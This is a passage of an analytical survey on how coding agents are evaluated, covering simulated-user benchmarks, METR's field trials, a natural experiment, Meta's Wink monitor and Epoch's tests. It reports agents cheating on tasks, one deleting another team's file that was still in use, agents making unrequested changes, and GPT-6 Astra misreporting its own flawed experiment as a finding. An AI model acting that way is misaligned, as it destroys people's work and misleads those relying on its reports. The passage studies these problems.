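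UserSWE counts a turn without a code edit as half a turn, which is in effect the penalty for asking a question. With a maximum of five turns, an agent that asks first and then gets the code right scores 0.9. An agent that guesses scores 1 if it is right and 0.8 if it needs a second turn. By the ask-or-act rule, asking is worthwhile under this scoring only if the guess is more likely wrong than right. In the earlier pagination example, a 10 percent chance of being wrong was enough to justify asking. An agent trained to do well on UserSWE could therefore learn to guess too often.

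*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests only whether an agent asks for missing information. It uses 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks, each with three to five necessary facts hidden, which the paper calls blockers. One task, for instance, omits the value a program should use when it can't read its input. The agent usually discovers the gap only after it has started work. It can then ask a question, and a language model returns the missing fact if the question targets a blocker and "irrelevant question" if it doesn't.

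Precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers the agent resolves. The score combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four of five blockers, its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 8 percent. Its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 14.5 percent, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

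With all the facts supplied, the four models tested solved 67 to 85 percent of the programming tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask, they solved 1.3 to 9.4 percent. These low rates understate the models' skill at finding blockers, because missing a single one normally means failing the task. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 percent of the blockers. If a task has four blockers and the agent finds each one independently with that probability, it finds all four in about 14 percent of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36 percent of the time. Its actual success rate was 39.3 percent. The test includes only tasks that models could hardly ever solve without asking, so the results do not show how often agents fail for this reason in ordinary work.

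Ask-F1 doesn't account for how much of the user's time a question or a wrong guess takes. Suppose a task has four blockers. One agent resolves two of them with two questions and guesses wrong on the other two. Another asks eight questions and resolves all four. Both have an Ask-F1 of 67 percent. If each question takes one minute of the user's time and each wrong guess takes ten, the first agent uses 22 minutes and the second uses eight. Similarly, in the results for programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models, 29.9 percent, but the highest success rate.

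| Benchmark | Tasks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Together | 109 | Corrections and nudges, reported separately from success |
| SWE-WhatIf | 58 in the ranking | Success, adjusted for all messages after the first |
| SWE-Interact | 75 | Success when the user reveals requirements gradually |
| UserSWE | 72 | Success, discounted for each turn |
| HiL-Bench | 300 | Whether the agent asks about what it can't find out |

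### How reliable are simulated users?

All these scores except HiL-Bench's depend on a language model behaving roughly like a person in conversation. The most direct checks of this assumption come from customer service, where an agent handles orders and returns for a shop. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared people in four countries with simulated users as they worked through such tasks with the same GPT-4o agent. The agent's success rate varied with the model that simulated the user, from 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

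The researchers then sorted 18 tasks into six levels of difficulty by how often the agent succeeded with simulated users, and compared its success rate with people at each level. For participants in the United States, the average gap between the two rates was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where its success rate with simulated users was 60 percent.

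Part of that gap probably comes from how the tasks were sorted. Each task's level was based on five runs, and a task that an agent solves once in seven tries on average has a 46 percent chance of failing five times in a row. Some of the "always failed" tasks would therefore have looked easier in a second round with the same simulator. The sorting can't explain the differences between groups of people, since all of them faced the same pool of tasks. The agent succeeded with 50.6 percent of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator also predicted results less accurately for the second group, with an average gap of 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for the first.

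*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start than the people did and pushed back less often when something went wrong. A benchmark that counts corrections from simulators like these will tend to make every agent look easier to work with than it is.

The coding benchmarks include measures to limit this problem. Raghavendra and colleagues gave their simulator a demanding personality and access to the agent's files, and used the original benchmarks' graders to judge the code. Wu, Luo and colleagues measured how users' style changes over 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant, and drew a fixed sequence of styles for each task so that every agent meets the same changes. Their simulated users may be vague or propose a wrong cause for a bug.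 Only 19 percent of the sessions in which code changed began with a user who was both clear and right about the cause.

Another defense of simulators is that they don't have to match people exactly to rank agents. If a simulator's leniency raises every agent's score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* itself concludes that simulators remain valuable for fast, repeatable comparisons, as long as researchers verify claims about real users with people.

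There is some evidence that changing the simulated user affects agents differently. In UserSWE, replacing the changeable user with one who was always clear and correct raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 0.580 to 0.656 but lowered Kimi K3's from 0.470 to 0.428. In SWE-Interact, GPT-5.5 solved two more tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user, but five fewer when GPT-5.5 played the user. These differences are small for tests of 50 and 75 tasks. The amount of conversation changed much more. Claude Opus 4.8 had 6.9 exchanges per task with one simulator and 11.8 with the other, although the tasks and the simulator's instructions were the same.

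Counts from different simulators are therefore not comparable. A ranking is more convincing if it stays the same when a different model plays the user.

### Counting misbehavior with no user present

A test can avoid simulated users by checking the agent's actions for misbehavior. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and five runs of each scenario variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

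This approach catches conduct a user would never notice, and its result doesn't depend on how patient or talkative the simulated user is. It could also cover wasted work. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, another of the tracker's 17 benchmarks concerns excessive token use.

But a cheating rate doesn't measure how much time each case wastes. Suppose one agent cheats in 8 percent of runs, and a person needs five minutes to spot and undo each case. That wastes 40 minutes over 100 runs. Another agent cheats in 0.8 percent of runs, but each case destroys a day's work, so it wastes an average of 384 minutes (0.8 × 480) over 100 runs. The rate also depends on how many opportunities to cheat the 25 scenarios contain, so multiplying it by the number of tasks in a working week doesn't give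 the number of incidents to expect.

Gray Swan could supply part of the missing figure by having people find and repair the damage in a sample of the runs, then publishing how many minutes that took alongside the rate. For the deleted file, the total would have to include the other team's time.

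## What field studies show that benchmarks do not

Field studies observe developers at work as they choose which tasks to give an agent and decide for themselves when to accept the result. In a benchmark, the designers choose the tasks and decide in advance what counts as a good result. Field studies can measure hours of real work, but it is much harder to isolate what the agent contributed.

### METR's first trial

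The best-known field experiment, which METR ran from February to June 2025, tested tools that are now obsolete, but its design is still unusually strict. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

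Listing the tasks before the coin flip kept the amount of work fixed. Earlier field experiments counted commits, pull requests or lines of code, which can rise when people split the same work into smaller pieces or write longer code.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, 39 percent among economists and 38 percent among machine learning researchers.

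The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times in both conditions, so they could usually tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged the effect of AI, so asking users how much time they lose to small misbehaviors may also give unreliable estimates.

The researchers also labeled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and analyzed 84 hours of them. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, and were idle somewhat more. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9 percent of their time and waiting took 4 percent. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

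Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the AI's low reliability, the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their deep knowledge of their own projects, the size and complexity of those projects, and unwritten knowledge that the AI didn't have. With 16 developers, the trial was too small to measure how much each contributed.

### The follow-up trial

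In August 2025, METR started a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, some from smaller and newer projects. METR (2026) published the results in February. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new developers took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero.

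METR distrusts these figures and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

Leaving out a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47 percent. If the developer withholds the tenth task from the study, the measured saving is zero.

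The lower pay of $50 an hour probably also made people more selective. Some developers didn't finish tasks they had been assigned by coin flip to do without AI, and one finished none of theirs.

Agents also made time harder to measure, because people worked on other things while the agents ran. If a task takes 30 minutes by hand and an agent also runs for 30 minutes, AI saves no elapsed time. But if the developer spends only ten of those minutes giving instructions and checking the result, AI saves two-thirds of the developer's time.

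METR thinks, based on conversations with participants, that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the trial very weak evidence of how much. Developers withheld tasks on which they expected the agent to do well, which probably also distorts any picture of misbehavior from such a trial.

### Estimating the time saved from transcripts

METR has also estimated time savings with a method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. It took 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work by hand. Dividing this estimate by the time the person spent gives the time savings factor, which ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

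The judge has to estimate only the work that an engineer without an agent would also have done. Its instructions therefore exclude:

- work that the user rejected
- work on a request that the user later abandoned
- setting up and managing agents
- explanations of code written in the same session
- fixes for trivial bugs that the agent introduced
- the writing of long design documents, beyond the time needed to arrive at the design.

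The person's time on all of these still counts in the denominator, so misbehavior lowers the factor, as it should. Suppose a feature would take 120 minutes by hand, and a person finishes it with an agent in 30, including ten minutes fixing the agent's trivial bugs. The factor is 120 / 30 = 4. Without those bugs, it would have been 120 / 20 = 6. If the judge mistakenly counted the bug fixes as 30 minutes of useful work, the factor would rise from 4 to 150 / 30 = 5, and the agent would get credit for repairing its own mistakes.

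METR calls the factor a soft upper bound on the real productivity gain. People use agents where they expect them to help, and they take on extra tasks that would not have been worth doing by hand. In one sample of eight pull requests, the staff member would have skipped about three and a half without AI. The judge also tends to count a task as a success when the user leaves without complaining, so failures that nobody noticed make the agent look more useful. METR compared the judge's estimates with 34 human estimates and found that they were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually too high.

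The measure of the user's time is also rough. It counts ten-minute windows in which the user typed at least one message, so it can count a five-second correction as ten minutes and miss half an hour of silent reading. The method could probably show whether someone works twice or ten times as fast with an agent, but not whether a better-behaved agent would save them another 5 percent of their time.

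The person with a factor of 13 ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while everyone else ran 1.5 or fewer. METR suspects that running several agents at once raises the factor, though some of the extra work may have had little value.

### What workers report and what they merge

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately how AI changed the speed of their work and its value. The two can differ, as when a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project hardly needs one. The median answer was that AI let respondents do their tasks three times as fast. On three questions about value, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times as much.

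The respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial measured a slowdown around the same time, although with different people and a different measure. METR's staff, who know about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 percent of the people METR invited by email answered, so the sample may lean toward those with strong opinions about AI.

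Epoch AI used three language models to estimate how long merged pull requests in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would each take an experienced engineer without AI. The study covers 41 core contributors who build Codex, not the people who use it. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2 percent of the contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of work by this estimate. A year earlier the figure was 2.0 percent, or two days out of 101.

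Like METR's factor, this is an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The 24-hour cutoff is also sensitive to differences between the judges' estimates. On the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

Misbehavior can raise this measure because the models assess each pull request separately. If an agent introduces a bug in one pull request and fixes it in the next, the hours for the fix count as additional output. METR, by contrast, instructs its judge to ignore such repairs when they happen within a single session.

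### A better model disappears for 19 days

Most field experiments compare work done with AI to work done without it. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), three such experiments with 4,867 developers found that AI increased the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, and by more for less experienced developers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a review of 39 studies which concluded that the effect depends heavily on the task, the developer's experience and their familiarity with the code. This would help explain why METR found that AI slowed down veterans of large projects.

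Anyone choosing between two agents also needs to know whether a model with a higher benchmark score gets more work done. A US export control directive happened to allow a test of this. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the directive suspended access to the model for 19 days. Most Fable 5 users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0 percent for Fable 5.

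Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub before, during and after the suspension, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The share of pull requests that developers merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

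That small number is only weak evidence against the benchmark, because there was little room for improvement. Before the release, the Fable 5 users were already merging 92.7 percent of their pull requests within seven days. Fable 5 failed about 35 percent fewer benchmark tasks than Opus 4.8. If it had also cut unmerged pull requests by 35 percent, the merge rate would have risen by 2.6 points. Hua's estimate for pull requests that used Fable 5 is a rise of 2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0). The evidence from the suspension is therefore consistent with all of the benchmark gain carrying over to pull requests, and also with none of it carrying over.

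Hua's second analysis is stronger evidence that the gain didn't carry over. It covers 1,208 developers who switched to a new model at one of five ordinary upgrades in 2026. Their merge rate, which started at 95 percent, changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). A 35 percent cut in unmerged pull requests would have raised it by nearly 2 points. However, the developers chose when to switch, and a fault in Claude Code may have lowered the results after one release. When Hua compared them with developers who didn't switch and gave each developer equal weight, the estimate was zero, plus or minus 2.5 points.

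Neither analysis measures how much steering the agents needed. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95 percent were merged by the person who opened them, and 90 percent had no approval from anyone else. A merge mostly shows that the person using the agent was satisfied in the end, not how many corrections it took.

Developers who spend less time on corrections could finish more work, so they might merge more pull requests. Developers who switched models merged 2.4 percent more per week than those who didn't, but the interval runs from −4.9 to +10.2 percent, so an improvement of several percent could easily have gone undetected.

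Faster work by one person may also make more work for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data that Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, collected from 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. The data are observational, so they can't show how much of the growth came from the agents' mistakes.

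### Wink

Unlike these studies, an experiment at Meta changed how its coding agent behaved. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a second system that watches the company's internal agent and corrects it as it works.

A language model reviewed about 42,900 recorded agent runs from five weeks and found at least one problem in 29.2 percent of them. The agent failed to follow instructions in 16.0 percent of runs, repeatedly misused its tools in 14.0 percent, made unrequested changes in 6.6 percent and got stuck in a loop in 5.2 percent. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 reduced only some of these problems. It ignored instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2 percent of runs instead of 18.7) but got stuck in loops more often (3.6 percent instead of 2.2).

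Every few steps, Wink sends the record of the run to a language model, which checks for these problems while the agent keeps working. If the model finds one, it writes a short correction, which the harness adds to the agent's conversation without showing the user. In one case, an engineer had asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent began reading the changes itself. Wink reminded it of the request, and the agent ran the tool.

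Another language model judged that the agent recovered in 91 percent of the runs with one correction and in 79 percent of those with several. These rates overstate how well Wink works, because the judge checked only the 15 steps after a correction, and agents sometimes recovered before a late correction arrived.

In a separate test with a comparison group, Wink checked one set of runs without sending corrections and found misbehavior in 18.6 percent of its checks. In another set, where it did send corrections, it found misbehavior in 15.1 percent, a drop of about a fifth. Wink can send a correction only after it detects a problem, so no correction could have prevented the first detection in a run.

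The researchers then turned Wink on for half of the agent's live traffic for 15 days.

| Measure | Change with Wink | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Engineer interventions per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% | 0.0096 |
| Running time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

The first three changes are statistically significant but small. An engineer who normally steps in 25 times a week would do so about 24 times. If the token count leaves out what Wink's own model used, the actual saving is smaller than reported.

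Some of Wink's corrections may have added to the engineers' work. When the agent drifted from its instructions, a correction could lead it to stop and ask the engineer how to proceed, and Nanda and colleagues noticed that this can increase the number of user turns. The experiment did not measure how long each intervention took or whether the engineers finished more work, so the 4.2 percent can't be converted into minutes.

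### Equal on an index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own office work, using the standards it applies to its employees. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The October round covered 11 tasks, including data analysis, graphic design and short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent.

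In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested their successors. The two nearly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met the employee standard.

The gap suggests that an index can miss large differences that matter to a particular employer. It is less clear how far the gap would generalize, because a trial graded by hand can't include many tasks. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, 11 tasks are only just enough to distinguish an average gap of 17 points from zero.

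The scores also don't measure how long the repairs would take. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment and gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models. Someone who caught this would have to rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusion, but they might miss it and publish the result. Fable 5.1's overcrowded chart could lose the same number of points, though a designer would notice the problem immediately.

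Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. That keeps the test difficult, but the average therefore understates how much of Epoch's work the models can do.

### Field studies and benchmarks compared

| Method | Realism | Control | Cost and speed | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Low to moderate | Same tasks for every agent | Low cost, hours or days | Work that is hard to grade |
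| Randomized trial | High | Random assignment of each task | High cost, months | People and tasks that depend on AI |
| Live test at a company | High | Random split of traffic | Low cost for a company with many users, weeks | Everyone outside the company |
| Natural experiment | High | An outside event and a comparison group | Low cost, but nobody can schedule one | Work that leaves no public record |
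| Transcript study | High | None, since a model guesses the time without AI | Low cost, days or weeks | Work done without an agent |
| Survey | Depends on memory | None | Low cost, weeks | People who don't answer |

A field study costs far more than a benchmark run. The pay for METR's first trial comes to about $74,000, not counting the work of labeling the recordings. One run through all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs $260 at Claude Code's average of $0.52 per attempt.

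Trials of this size also can't detect small effects. With 246 tasks, METR's margin of error was roughly 16 percent. METR would need about 2,400 equally varied tasks, and more than $700,000 in pay, to reduce it to 5 percent. A trial like METR's would miss an improvement like Wink's, which Meta could detect because thousands of developers were already using its agent.

Field trials also take long enough that the agents they study can change before the results are published. METR's second trial took about six months from start to publication, and top scores on SWE-Bench Pro have risen from 23 to 80 percent in not much longer.

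Benchmarks are better for comparing agents, because every agent can get the same job. They can include a simulated user, and the rankings from two such tests largely agreed with a leaderboard based on real users. But a benchmark can't show which jobs people would give an agent, or whether they would read its work before accepting it. Records of real sessions, such as SWE-chat, can help show which jobs people give agents.

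Selection affects both kinds of evidence. Benchmark designers leave out work they can't grade, and METR's volunteers left out work they didn't want to do without AI. An evaluator who wants to know how troublesome an agent is would do best to compare agents on a benchmark first, then run a live test with the top two and measure how much time people spend on each agent.

### How much is due to misbehavior?

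Benchmark scores have risen much faster than any measured gain in finished work. Small misbehaviors could explain part of the difference, but the field studies suggest other causes as well.

Task choice probably explains most of Hua's result. Developers were giving the agents work the older model could already do, and their pull request descriptions suggest they didn't move on to harder tasks after an upgrade. If a task is easy for both models, an 11-point lead on difficult benchmark problems doesn't affect whether the work gets done. It could still affect how many corrections the work needs, which Hua didn't measure.

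Review standards differ so much between studies that they can enlarge the gap or hide it. The projects in METR's first trial had strict rules for documentation and tests, and in a later review with maintainers, METR found that the maintainers would reject many patches that pass a benchmark. In Hua's sample, nearly everyone merged their own work, so quality problems may have gone unnoticed.

Lack of practice with the tools seems to explain less of the slowdown. In METR's first trial, developers showed no clear improvement during their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and those who had used it before were slowed about as much as the others. More than 50 hours of practice might still have helped.

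The screen recordings from that trial allow a rough estimate of the time lost to misbehavior. On average, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and about 11 of those minutes went to reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. If misbehavior caused all 11, it would account for a little over half of the 19 extra minutes. It must have caused fewer, since people have to review good code too, but it may also have caused some of the testing and debugging, which the researchers labeled separately.

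Wink gives a second estimate, from a newer agent. Its corrections reduced detected misbehavior by about 19 percent and engineer interventions by 4.2 percent. If interventions fell in proportion to misbehavior, removing all detected misbehavior would prevent about 23 percent of interventions. By the same calculation, it would save 28 percent of tokens. That is fairly close to the 21 to 23 percent of cost that Hu and colleagues traced, in most of their setups, to three kinds of repetition.

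Judging by its p-value, the drop in interventions could plausibly be from 1 to 8 percent, which puts the share due to misbehavior between about 5 and 40 percent. The two drops also come from different sets of runs, and the cases that Wink failed to correct may be the ones that need the most help from engineers.

Both estimates are consistent with misbehavior causing about a quarter of the trouble, but neither supports the claim that it causes most of the gap between benchmarks and real work. Preventing a quarter of the interventions would still be worthwhile. In the earlier example with six-minute corrections, an engineer who steps in 25 times a week would save more than half an hour each week.
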